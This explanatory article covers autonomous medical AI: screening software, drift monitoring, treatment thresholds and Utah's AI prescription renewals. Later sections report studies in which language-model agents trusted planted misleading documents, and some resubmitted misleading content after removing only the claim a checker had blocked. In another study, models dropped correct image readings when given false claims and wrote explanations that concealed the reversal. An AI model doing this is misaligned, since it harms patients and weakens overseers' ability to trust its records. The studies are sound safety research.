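IDx-DR, an eye-screening program that the US authorised in 2018, gives the patient a result without a specialist reading the images. Staff at a general clinic photograph the retinas of a person with diabetes, and the software checks for diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, it gives no result.

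Michael Abràmoff led the pivotal trial of IDx-DR and founded the company behind it. Ten US primary care sites enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. An independent reading centre established the true diagnosis from wider photographs and retinal scans. The software's result could be compared with that diagnosis for 819 participants.

| | More than mild retinopathy | Mild or none |
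|---|---|---|
| Referred to a specialist | 173 | 65 |
| Told to rescreen in 12 months | 25 | 556 |
| Total | 198 | 621 |

The software's sensitivity was 87% and its specificity 90%. Of the 581 people told to come back in a year, 25 (4%) had disease that warranted a referral. Most retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screen may still catch the missed disease in time if the patient returns. The software's value also depends on what care patients would otherwise get. Many people with diabetes skip their yearly eye examination, and without the software they would have none. A programme in which specialists already examine everyone would gain less from the software and could lose more.

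In England, some hospitals use software in a similar way for suspected skin cancer. DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, assesses a magnified photograph of a mole or other lesion taken with a smartphone. Patients with suspicious lesions are sent to a dermatologist, while those whose lesions the software classifies as harmless can leave the urgent cancer pathway without seeing a dermatologist. At early sites, a dermatologist still checked the lesions of patients the software had flagged for discharge. In 2025 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on new technology, conditionally recommended DERM for three years while hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin.

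Chelsea and Westminster Hospital in London has reported that DERM is 99.9% accurate at ruling out melanoma, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers. The share of melanomas missed at that accuracy depends on how common melanoma is among the lesions assessed. Suppose DERM clears 5,000 of 10,000 lesions and is right about 99.9% of those it clears, missing five melanomas. Those five are 2.5% of all the melanomas if the 10,000 lesions included 200, but 10% if they included 50.

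### How large a trial has to be

If the software clears n women in a trial and misses no cancer, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. This is the rule of three, which applies to any event that does not occur in n cases. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no miss is (1 − r)^n, or approximately e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3.

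To rule out a rate of one missed cancer per 1,000 cleared women, a trial needs 3,000 women cleared by the software and no missed cancers among them. If the software clears 57% of examinations, the trial has to screen about 5,300 women and then follow them until the next screen to count interval cancers.

The rule also helps with published claims. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit highlights study on ChestLink application* reports a Finnish study of 10,000 chest X-rays in which ChestLink missed no critical finding. The software cleared 36.4% of the normal X-rays, so it cannot have cleared many more than 3,640. Missing nothing in 3,640 still leaves room for a rate of 0.8 per 1,000. (Oxipit also supplied the language software that sorted the radiologists' reports into normal and abnormal.)

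Many good detectors would fail a trial if they had to miss no cancers to pass. In MASAI, radiologists found about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations scored 1 to 7. A detector with that miss rate would be at one-fifth of the limit, but it would still miss at least one cancer in 45% of trials with 3,000 cleared women. A larger trial can allow a few misses and still show that the miss rate is below the limit.

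| Missed cancers allowed | Cleared women needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.2 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 75% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 87% |
| 3 | 7,760 | 93% |

These figures depend on what counts as a miss. The MASAI rate includes only cancers that a radiologist found at screening. Interval cancers occurred in another 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group as a whole. A trial that counted them all as misses would be much harder to pass, although some were not visible at screening.

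One per 1,000 is also a lenient limit for breast screening. The detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity misses seven cancers among 8,944 unflagged women, or 0.8 per 1,000, so it would meet the limit despite missing a tenth of all cancers. To show that a detector meets a limit of one per 10,000, a study would need 30,000 cleared women without a miss. Because radiologists miss cancers too, the more useful measure is how many more women come to harm when nobody reads the images, which requires a comparison group and far more women.

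### Monitoring in place of the human check

When a radiologist reads every examination, each reading also tests the software. Radiologists found the 20 cancers in PRAIM's tagged examinations this way. If nobody reads the cleared images, a programme needs other ways to notice that the software has started to fail.

An input check can examine the images before the detector scores them. It confirms, for example, that all four views are present and that the programme has tested the detector on that machine and software version. Anything that fails the check goes to a radiologist. Such a check could have caught the UK upgrade that roughly tripled a detector's recall rate, if it had been set to treat a new version as unfamiliar.

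Sites can also monitor for signs of drift, which is a change in performance as machines, patients or working practices change. Suppose that a site screens 200 women a day and the software usually clears 114 of them, or 57%. That number would vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 7. An alarm set at three standard deviations would go off below 93 or above 135. If a faulty machine pushed the number to 150, the alarm would go off the same day. A shift of three percentage points would reach the alarm limit only after around 12 days of data were pooled.

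These signals come almost entirely from healthy women. If a new machine blurred the fine specks that reveal some cancers, those cancers would score lower and the software might clear them. But fewer than one woman in 100 has cancer, so the overall spread of scores would barely change and the alarm would not go off.

Radiologists can look for missed cancers directly by auditing a sample of the images the software cleared. If the software misses 0.2 cancers per 1,000 cleared women, a monthly audit of 5,000 images will contain one missed cancer on average and take about 100 hours to read. If the miss rate doubles, the audit will contain two on average. But finding two in one month could easily be chance, so confirming that the rate had doubled might take many months.

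Auditors can find more cancers per hour by concentrating on scores just below the threshold. In the early MASAI data, radiologists found cancer about 24 times as often at scores of 8 or 9 as at lower scores. But auditors also need a random sample from the whole range, because the most worrying failure is a cancer that the software scores as entirely normal.

A programme can find cancers that everyone missed by matching the women it cleared to a cancer registry and counting interval cancers, but these can take two years or more to appear. In two years, the site in the example would clear about 57,000 more women, assuming 250 working days a year.

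When a signal crosses its limit, the system can stop clearing images and return them all to radiologists. This works only if the programme has kept enough radiologists to read them. At the example site, the number of examinations that need a radiologist would rise from 86 to 200 a day, and a staff cut to match the lower figure could not keep up for long. The programme would also have to decide how many cleared images to read again, since the fault may have begun well before the alarm.

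Vara says its monitoring system, ATMON, does much of this. According to the company, it sets and monitors each site's threshold, tracks changes in equipment and daily performance, monitors detection and recall rates, and returns a site to full radiologist reading when a signal leaves its limits. Vara compares it to an aircraft's autopilot, which hands control back to the pilot when necessary. However, an autopilot detects within seconds that the aircraft has left its course, whereas a missed cancer may stay hidden for years. Neither announcement gives the limits, how often a site has crossed them, or how quickly the system detects a rise in missed cancers, so outsiders cannot yet judge how well it works.

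### Who labels the audit

An audit of the software is only as reliable as the diagnoses it uses for comparison. If auditors can see that the software called an image normal, they may agree for that reason. Taib's readers found 71% of the cancers the software had missed when they read without AI, but only 39% when they read with it. In an audit sample with ten such cancers, auditors who can't see the software's result might find seven, while auditors who can see it might find four. The second audit would make the software look safer, even though both examined the same images.

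Test results can also favour software if the labels used for scoring come from the same source as the labels it learned from. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian secondary-school students to judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with AI help and once without. The AI had learned from the labels of a public image collection. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without AI to 65.3% with it.

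The researchers then asked three radiology doctors to grade the X-rays without seeing the old labels or the AI's output. The panel classed 23 of the 50 as indeterminate. On the other 27, AI help raised the students' accuracy from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could have been chance. Most of the original improvement came from students agreeing more often with the collection's labels on the 23 knees that the panel could not classify. On those images, students changed 116 answers to match the labels after seeing the AI's answer, and changed 26 that had already matched to ones that did not.

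This supports the concern about audits only by analogy. The students had no medical training, and the study did not test labels that experts had made with AI help. The panel members often disagreed, so their grades may be no more accurate than the old ones. Baltay and colleagues also found no sign that the AI and the old labels shared a tendency to miss disease. Still, a hospital audit could have the same problem if reviewers settle borderline images with the software's help and then count their agreement with it as accuracy. It is safer to hide the software's output from reviewers, let them record "uncertain", and confirm their readings with biopsies and later diagnoses where possible.

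### The argument among radiologists

Supporters of letting software clear normal images without a reader point first to workload. Vara notes that about 97% of the mammograms that screening programmes read twice are normal. Bernstein and colleagues cite a study in which the workload of on-call emergency radiologists quadrupled between 2006 and 2020. Supporters also argue that tired readers make mistakes, and that fewer routine images would leave them more alert for difficult ones. That is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The shortage of radiologists is the stronger argument, particularly where an image would otherwise wait for weeks or never reach one.

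Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026) reports that the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the US, told a conference in 2026 that it could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulation allowed. He added that AI was now better than people at spotting breast cancers. The screening trials do not support replacement on that scale, because their gains came from radiologists who worked with AI.

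Radiologists debated whether software should read chest X-rays on its own at the December 2025 meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Carey's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?* reports that Saurabh Jha of the University of Pennsylvania argued that a chest X-ray is now a data point, like a white blood cell count. Pathologists don't repeat a machine's cell count, so he saw no need for a radiologist to confirm every X-ray. For X-rays taken at the bedside, he would have the software report only the position of tubes and lines, whether the lungs are better or worse aerated, and any collapsed lung.

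The comparison with laboratory cell counters works if the doctor who ordered the X-ray wants one of the answers the software can give. But a doctor who asks why a patient has been coughing for two months wants someone to notice whatever the X-ray shows. Laboratories also regularly test their cell counters against samples with known values. Hospitals would need a similar check for X-ray software, such as planted images with known diagnoses.

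Warren Gefter, also of the University of Pennsylvania, argued that current models are not accurate, reliable or comprehensive enough to interpret chest X-rays alone. Comprehensiveness is the hardest of these to fix with more testing. If a finding occurs in one X-ray in 10,000, a test set the size of the Danish one has a 14% chance of containing at least one example. Without an example, nobody can tell from the test whether the software would notice the finding. A radiologist may recognise a rare or incidental finding from general training, though radiologists miss these too.

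The kind of error matters as well as the number. Plesner also led a later Danish study of a different tool, whose mistakes were on average potentially more serious than those in radiologists' reports. In AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?*, Plesner attributes this to radiologists taking the patient's situation into account. They might overlook a faint shadow in a healthy person but search for it in a patient with fever.

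In an informal poll reported in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, 68.4% sided with Gefter and 31.6% with Jha. The two men disagree less than that split suggests, because Gefter accepts that AI does well at narrow tasks, including identifying normal X-rays and screening for tuberculosis where the disease is common and doctors are scarce. He said that autonomous use had already begun there. Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford, who judged the debate, thought AI was not ready to work alone, partly because, she said, 15% to 20% of AI-written reports contain unsupported statements. That is a serious objection to software that writes whole reports, but it has little bearing on a detector whose only output is "clearly normal".

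In 2020, the American College of Radiology and RSNA wrote to the US regulator, the FDA, to oppose autonomous software "at this time", including software that identifies normal examinations (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). The societies argued that algorithms often performed poorly on varied patients and equipment, that nobody had a way to ensure performance over time, and that software could not use context or identify secondary findings as a physician does. They wanted the FDA to wait until supervised AI was in wide use and had a documented safety record.

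In breast screening, MASAI and PRAIM have since met much of that last condition in Europe, together covering more than half a million women. Companies also sell monitoring systems, although Gefter said in December 2025 that the continuous, real-time drift detection autonomous AI would need did not exist. Vara announced its certificate nine months later and credited ATMON with making it possible. If the company published ATMON's limits, its alarms and the cancers found in cleared women, outsiders could check whether ATMON provides the detection Gefter said was missing. Even if it does, the societies' concern about secondary findings would remain, because monitoring a breast cancer detector does not enable it to detect other conditions.

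## Why acting on a flag differs from looking again

Even where software clears healthy patients without a clinician's review, a clinician sees the patients it flags. Software could also act on the flag, for example by issuing a prescription, messaging the patient or guiding a surgical instrument. How likely illness should be before the software acts depends on how much the action would harm a healthy patient and how much it would help an ill one.

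### The treatment threshold

Doctors often must decide whether to treat a patient before they know whether the patient has the disease. They may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill and needs quick action, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* uses these two examples to introduce a formula that the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer developed in the 1970s.

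Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, define its terms. The benefit B is how much better off a patient with the disease is with treatment than without it, after side effects. The harm H is how much worse off a patient without the disease is with treatment than without it. If p is the probability of disease, treating gains p × B on average and loses (1 − p) × H. The gain and the loss are equal when p × B = (1 − p) × H, and solving for p gives the treatment threshold:

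p = H / (H + B)

Treatment does more good than harm on average when the probability of disease is above a threshold. That threshold is 50% if the benefit of treating someone with the disease equals the harm of treating someone without it, and 10% if the benefit is nine times the harm.

### A recall, a biopsy and an operation

The same formula works for any action, including a recall after screening. In *Estimating the Relative Utility of Screening Mammography*, Abbey, Eckstein and Boone (2013) used data from a large trial of digital mammography to estimate the ratio of benefit to harm. They assumed that the readers had balanced missed cancers against false alarms in the best possible way, and worked out which values would make that true. Detecting a cancer was worth about 162 times as much as avoiding the recall of a healthy woman, with estimates from 66 to 227 under other assumptions. A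 ratio of 162 means that a recall is justified when the probability of cancer is above about 0.6%. The ratio is also close to the 142 false flags per missed cancer that the Youden index implied in the earlier example. Because the method assumes that the readers chose the best balance, it cannot show whether they did.

The table below rounds that ratio to 160 and measures everything in units of one needless recall. The harm values for the biopsy and the operation are invented for illustration.

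| Action | Harm to a healthy woman | Benefit to a woman with cancer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall for more images | 1 | 160 | 0.6% |
| Needle biopsy | 3 | 160 | 1.8% |
| Operation on the breast | 80 | 160 | 33% |

In the earlier example of 10,000 women, about 6% of those flagged had cancer, which is well above the threshold for a recall but far below the threshold for an operation. Recalling all 1,056 flagged women would benefit the 63 with cancer by 10,080 units and harm the 993 healthy women by 993 units. Operating on all of them would bring the same benefit but harm the healthy women by 79,440 units.

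The 6% also exceeds the threshold for a biopsy, yet radiologists usually take more images first, because these do less harm and rule out many of the false flags. Pauker and Kassirer dealt with this choice in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). When a further test is available, a doctor should use it if the probability of disease lies between two thresholds, withhold treatment below the lower one, and treat without testing above the upper one. For a test with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp that itself does harm L, *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives an upper threshold equivalent to

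p = (Sp × H − L) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B)

Suppose a biopsy detects 97% of cancers, correctly clears 99% of healthy women and does 3 units of harm. Operating without a biopsy then makes sense only if the chance of cancer is above 91%, rather than the 33% that would apply if no biopsy were available. If a detector finds 90% of the cancers in the example, 91% of its flags will be correct only if it falsely flags no more than about six of the 9,930 healthy women.

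Radiologists set an even higher bar for surgery. Under the BI-RADS scale in the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), they recommend a biopsy when the likelihood of cancer is above 2%, and still recommend a biopsy rather than surgery when it is 95% or more. One good reason is that the tissue also shows the type of cancer, which the formula ignores but which affects the choice of treatment. Even after a biopsy has proved cancer, a team of specialists decides on the kind and timing of treatment (Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues, *BI-RADS v2025*, 2026).

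### Whose harms and benefits

A calculated treatment threshold depends on the values used in the formula, and doctors' values may differ from those. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed studies of when to treat suspected tuberculosis of the lungs without proof. Calculated thresholds are around a 2% to 3% probability of disease, but most doctors say they would not treat below 20% to 50%. In one study, 28 health professionals in Rwanda put the threshold at 52.5%. A calculation from the factors they considered relevant gave 2.8%, or 11.9% if it also included cost and regret.

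Part of the gap may come from a feeling that killing a patient with an unnecessary treatment is worse than letting one die of an untreated disease. Whether that feeling is a mistake or a defensible moral view, a developer who lets software start treatment has to choose a threshold for doing so, and where it falls between 3% and 50% would change the care of many patients.

The threshold also depends on the patient. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' proposed version of the formula, a patient who minds a treatment's harm twice as much, relative to the disease, has a threshold twice as high. One fixed threshold therefore cannot suit both a patient who fears bleeding more and one who fears a second blood clot more.

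They also warn against using the formula when the "disease" is the event that treatment is meant to prevent, such as a second clot, because the calculation then counts the event twice. Doctors should instead treat when the risk of the event exceeds the treatment's harm divided by the share of events it prevents. If a drug causes a serious bleed in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots, and a bleed and a clot are equally bad, the threshold is 2.5%. This matters for software because some models detect a disease and others predict an event.

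### How much checking an action needs

A threshold sets how likely disease must be before a hospital acts. Other properties of the action determine whether a person should check each case first or can review it later.

Review after the fact protects a patient only if someone notices the error and undoes the action before it does harm. A surgeon can't put back tissue after removing it, but a clerk can cancel a needless recall with a phone call. A pharmacist can stop a wrong prescription before the patient takes the first dose, and sometimes stopping later doses is still soon enough.

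Actions also differ in how much they depend on information that a flag leaves out. An X-ray may show pneumonia, but not that the patient is allergic to penicillin, takes a drug that interacts with the antibiotic, or has refused further treatment. Software can look some of this up, but records are often incomplete, and a doctor can ask the patient about what is missing.

Some false flags are hard to discover after someone has acted on them. If a healthy woman has a biopsy, the result comes back benign and the clinic learns that the flag was false. But if a healthy man takes antibiotics for an infection he never had, he feels well afterwards and his record shows a cure. Monitoring finds few errors like this, so checking the flag before treatment is more important.

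It also matters who can stop the action. A woman who receives a letter about a biopsy can ask questions or decline, but a patient under anaesthetic can do neither. When an order passes through a pharmacist, a nurse and the patient, each can catch a mistake, although each may assume that someone else has already checked.

Finally, one software fault can affect far more patients than one doctor's mistake. In the earlier monitoring example, a site that screened 200 women a day needed about 12 days of data to detect a shift of three percentage points. If 100 such sites installed the same faulty update and each monitored only its own results, they would screen 240,000 women in that time, and about 7,200 would get a different result because of the fault. If the sites pooled their data, they could detect the shift within a day, and trying the update at a few sites first would limit the damage.

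### When waiting does more harm

One objection to checking is that it takes time and the checker can be wrong, and patients suffer from both. Waiting for more certainty is less worthwhile when the patient is sicker, as a study described by De Rooij and colleagues illustrates. South African clinicians decided what to do about hypothetical patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, and the researchers inferred from their decisions how probable tuberculosis had to be before they would treat it. This threshold was 79.6% for a stable hospital patient and 3.4% for an unstable one. With a rapid laboratory test available, the calculated threshold for treating without the test was 97% for the stable patient and 23% for the unstable one.

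A doctor's mistakes reduce the benefit of checking the software. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 operations, of which 50 are wrong, and a doctor stops 35 of the wrong ones but also 10 of the 950 right ones. In the units from the breast example, the check prevents 35 × 80 = 2,800 units of harm and loses 10 × 160 = 1,600 units of benefit. The net gain is 1,200 units, or 1.2 per patient. If waiting for the check harms the average patient by more than 1.2 units, patients do better without it. If the doctor stops 20 of the right operations instead of 10, the check does net harm even if it takes no time.

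Waiting an hour for a doctor to check the software's flag does almost no harm before a planned breast operation, so the check is easy to justify. For a patient who is bleeding heavily, the delay may do more harm than the errors the check would catch. A hospital can often avoid choosing between delay and error by letting the software start steps that staff can cancel, such as reserving a scanner or calling a team, while a doctor checks any step that can't be undone.

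### Errors over several steps

An action usually depends on several steps. Software might have to find the abnormality, assign it to the correct patient and side, read the history, choose an action and record it. If each of k steps is right with probability q and errors are independent, all k are right with probability q^k. If each step is 98% reliable, five steps are all right about 90% of the time, and ten steps about 82%. For all five to be right 99% of the time, each has to be about 99.8% reliable.

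A doctor who catches 70% of errors at the end of the five steps cuts the share of cases with an error from 9.6% to 2.9%. Catching 70% after every step cuts it to almost the same level, 3.0%. But a check at the end works this well only if the early errors are still visible and no step has already harmed the patient.

Errors at different steps may not be independent. If one misleading letter causes mistakes at three steps, fewer cases contain an error than the formula predicts. But the mistakes in those cases are consistent with one another, so a doctor who compares parts of the record finds nothing odd.

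### Six agents in a simulated radiology department

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) measured how often misleading documents lead AI agents to make wrong entries in patient records. In October 2026, researchers at the Charité hospital in Berlin gave routine paperwork to six agents in a simulated radiology department. Each agent was a language model that could use software tools to search a patient's records and write entries in them. The agents recorded findings and whether anyone had told the referring doctor, drafted the radiology section for tumour boards (meetings where specialists plan cancer treatment), and updated the status of recommended follow-up scans. They worked from text and did not interpret images.

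The researchers wrote 48 fictional cases. For 43 of them, they also wrote a version in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. In one case, a transfer letter placed a collapsed lung on the left, while the department's own report placed it on the right. Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three levels of safeguard, for 1,638 episodes in total.

The first level checked only basics, such as whether the agent had permission to write the entry. The second added 11 fixed rules. For example, a cited report had to exist and be current, and a conversation the agent claimed had taken place had to be documented. The third added another language model, Gemma-4-31B, which compared each proposed entry with the patient's documents. A safeguard could block an entry before it reached the record and return a reason, and the agent could then revise the entry up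 to twice.

Three radiologists decided beforehand which errors were of high severity, meaning that they could have immediate consequences for the patient.

| | Permissions only | With fixed rules | With rules and a checking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a high-severity error | 19.4% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| Without a misleading document | 14.9% | 11.5% | 8.3% |
| With a misleading document | 25.0% | 21.6% | 17.4% |
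| Tasks completed correctly | 60.1% | 63.4% | 64.9% |

Together, the safeguards prevented about a third of these errors, lowering the error rate by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The reduction from the rules alone could have been due to chance. The choice of agent made more difference than the safeguards. With permissions only, the error rate ranged from 7.3% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 to 27.1% for GLM-5.3, although Sonnet may have had an advantage because a Claude model helped draft the cases. The results for individual agents were too imprecise to show whether the safeguards helped any one of them.

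The agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the episodes that contained one, and the share was the same whether or not a high-severity error followed. Of the 268 high-severity wrong statements they wrote in these episodes, 156 (58%) cited the document. The typical failure was therefore believing the document rather than overlooking it, although MiniMax M3 made most of its errors without opening it. Requiring a source for every statement cannot catch errors that come from trusting the wrong source.

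Rules did help when the mistake was about where a document belonged. In one case, a CT scan showed an unexpected clot in the arteries of the lung, with no record that anyone had told the referring doctor. An X-ray report from the day before recorded a different finding, which had been passed on by telephone. GLM-5.3 tried to add that finding, marked as communicated, to the summary of the CT scan, so a reader might have thought the doctor already knew about the scan. A rule blocked the entry because the report belonged to another examination. The agent removed it and asked that someone tell the doctor about the clot. The same agent never made that request when it had permissions only.

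Of the 502 high-severity errors, 227 arose when an agent wrote its entry and 275 when it reported the task as complete. None were recorded during reading, largely because the method counted only entries and claims as errors. If an agent misjudged a letter while reading it, the mistake could be counted only once it appeared in an entry or claim. The figures therefore don't give the reliability of each step in the multiplication above.

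The agents also tended to make errors in the same cases. With permissions only, no agent made a high-severity error in 21 of the 48 cases, while all six made one in three others. A hospital that used a second agent as a backup would therefore benefit least in the cases where the first was most likely to make an error.

### A model as the checker

With rules and the checking model, the safeguards blocked 595 actions in 546 episodes, and 404 of those blocks (68%) stopped correct entries. With the rules alone, the share was 64%. These unnecessary blocks did little harm in the simulation because the agents revised their entries. If a hospital sent every blocked entry to a doctor, about two-thirds of the alerts would be false, and the doctor might start approving entries without reading them.

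In 41 of the 170 episodes with at least one justified block, a high-severity error still reached the record. Sometimes the agent removed only the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

Eminovic and colleagues repeated the test for two agents with a more capable checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, in place of Gemma. It blocked about half as many actions, but a similar share of its blocks were unnecessary and the agents made no fewer high-severity errors. One run with two agents could easily miss a modest benefit, but the result fits the researchers' explanation that the remaining errors rest on statements that look well supported to both the checker and the agent. A checker would be more independent if it could use evidence the agent had not seen, such as the scan itself or an answer from the ward. The researchers suggest flagging any statement that conflicts with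 another source and having a person confirm a task before the agent closes it.

The 13.2% figure does not measure the error rate of agents in hospitals, because the cases were synthetic and in German, and nearly half the versions contained a planted misleading statement. A program scored the entries, and no independent radiologists checked its scoring of the agents' work. None of the documents contained hidden instructions, so the study did not test deliberate attacks, which might raise the rate. The study also had no human comparison group. Eminovic and colleagues point out that people record the wrong side, leave urgent results unacknowledged and fail to complete recommended follow-up scans. An ordinary department given the same cases would have made some of these errors too.

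### False findings from a tool or a colleague

In August 2026, Roy and colleagues tested agents that do look at images. They gave four Claude models 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. Each model first answered from the image alone, then received the opposite of the true finding, either from an image-analysis tool it could choose to call or in a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table includes only questions the model answered correctly from the image alone.

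| Model | Correct answers abandoned after the tool's false finding | Correct answers abandoned after the "radiologist's" false finding |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 15 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Opus 5 | 1 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Opus 5 looks almost immune to a faulty tool, possibly because it did not use the tool's findings. In 16 of 18 cases, it gave the same answer whether the finding was true or false, so a correct tool would rarely have helped it. Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it never received the false finding in those cases.

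Deferring to a radiologist can be reasonable. The models answered between 72% and 90% of the questions correctly on their own, and a real radiologist who disagreed with them might often be right. In this audit, however, the radiologist's contradicting claim was always false by design. The tool's finding arrived as structured data and the radiologist's as ordinary text in the conversation, so the audit does not show that the word "radiologist" persuaded the models. The audit used 20 questions instead of the planned 251 and tested models from only one company, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

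Telling the models to verify automated findings against the image seemed to help. With that instruction, Haiku 4.5 switched from a correct answer to the tool's in nine of 18 cases, down from 15. Two of the other three models also improved, but the test was so small that these changes could be due to chance.

The models' explanations would have been of little use to someone checking them afterwards. According to the language model that sorted them, they almost never mentioned that the new finding contradicted the earlier answer. On one chest X-ray, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm as normally domed. After the false claim, it agreed with the radiologist and wrote that the dome was lost. A doctor who read only the second explanation would see a confident description and would have to open the X-ray to discover that it was wrong.

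## Prescribing medicines

A prescription starts weeks or months of treatment, most of which the patient takes at home with no clinician watching. If a detector finds signs of heart failure on a chest X-ray, its score helps only with the diagnosis. A doctor still has to confirm the diagnosis, look for the cause and ask about other medicines, since a common painkiller such as ibuprofen can make heart failure worse. Kidney function affects which drugs are safe and at what dose, and pregnancy rules out lisinopril, a standard heart and blood pressure drug that can harm a fetus. The patient's preferences matter too. A lorry driver, for example, may not want a morning pill that makes him urinate every hour. Someone also has to arrange a blood test a week or two after the first dose and act on the result.

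Renewing an existing prescription is easier for software than choosing a first one. A clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug, and the patient has been taking it, so the software mainly has to check whether anything has changed. The US state of Utah began by allowing software to renew prescriptions. In October 2026 it also let software choose a patient's first prescription from photographs of the face.

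### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the authority that licenses a profession can agree not to enforce certain state rules against one company for a limited time. In October 2025 the two bodies signed such an agreement with Doctronic, a New York company that runs a health chatbot. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed text despite its title, sets out the procedure.

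The patient first proves their identity through an outside verification company. They then photograph the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks the name and identifies the drug and dose. Next it queries Surescripts, a national prescription network. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.

The chatbot then asks the patient what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether they have had side effects, new illnesses or the blood tests that the drug requires. It also asks about allergies and other medicines. According to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the software checks the answers against a commercial drug database for interactions and other reasons to avoid the drug. If the case fits the guidelines, the software recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. It is not allowed to start a new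 drug or change a dose.

The software must pass a case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is too complex or the patient may have a complication from the drug. Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can also send it to a physician.

The list of about 190 permitted medicines excludes controlled substances and injections but includes blood thinners, antidepressants and diabetes drugs. For all of these, the software depends heavily on what patients tell it. A commentator in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, but the software cannot.

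### Less review at each stage

The agreement reduces human review in three stages. For the first 250 patients, a physician approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software sends renewals itself and physicians review all of them afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The first stage is advisory use if the physician actually judges each case. The other two are autonomous use with later review.

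Later review can still do some good. A physician who spots a mistake after a few days can phone the patient and tell them to stop before they have taken most of a 90-day supply, but that won't help a patient who has a serious bleed on the second day. In the last stage, physicians would review only one in ten renewals, plus any others that a patient or pharmacist raised a concern about.

The state has since made the first stage stricter. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and that the office must approve the move. The old rule required only 250 for the whole pilot, which might have been mostly blood pressure and cholesterol pills, with hardly any blood thinners. The new number is still small for detecting rare harms. If the software wrongly renewed a dangerous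 prescription once in 1,000 renewals, a set of 250 would have a 78% chance of containing no such case.

The signed agreement uses the rate at which physicians agree with the software as a benchmark but sets no minimum rate.

### The first five months

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. The company's founders co-wrote the study, and urgent care is a poor guide to prescription renewals because most patients come with a new complaint. A commentary in JAMA Health Forum, summarised in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), described the evidence before launch as limited.

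In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The table applies these percentages, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, to 1,000 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Renewal recommended, first physician agreed | 655 |
| Renewal recommended, only the second physician agreed | 43 |
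| Renewal recommended, neither physician agreed | 22 |
| Escalated, physician agreed with the escalation | 193 |
| Escalated, physician thought it overcautious | 87 |

The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, that physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician looked at the case. The second usually thought the existing information was enough. At least one physician accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.

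The 97% overstates agreement because a second physician saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first had accepted, and had hesitated over 5% of them, both physicians would have accepted about 622 of the 720 recommended renewals, or 86%.

Agreement also does not guarantee safety. The physicians judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug and the chatbot did not find it, the software and both physicians could agree on a wrong renewal. The state has begun an independent review, which matters because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and the company charges for each renewal. Fierce Healthcare also describes the sample as small. If it contained 200 recommended renewals, for example, the 95% confidence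 interval around the 91% would run from about 86% to 94%.

Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overcautious. These cases caused some delay and took up physicians' time, but the state called such caution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Unless the software also became better at distinguishing safe renewals from unsafe ones, this would reduce needless escalations but increase wrong renewals, as moving a detector's threshold does. After such a change, the results from the first five months would describe a version no longer in use.

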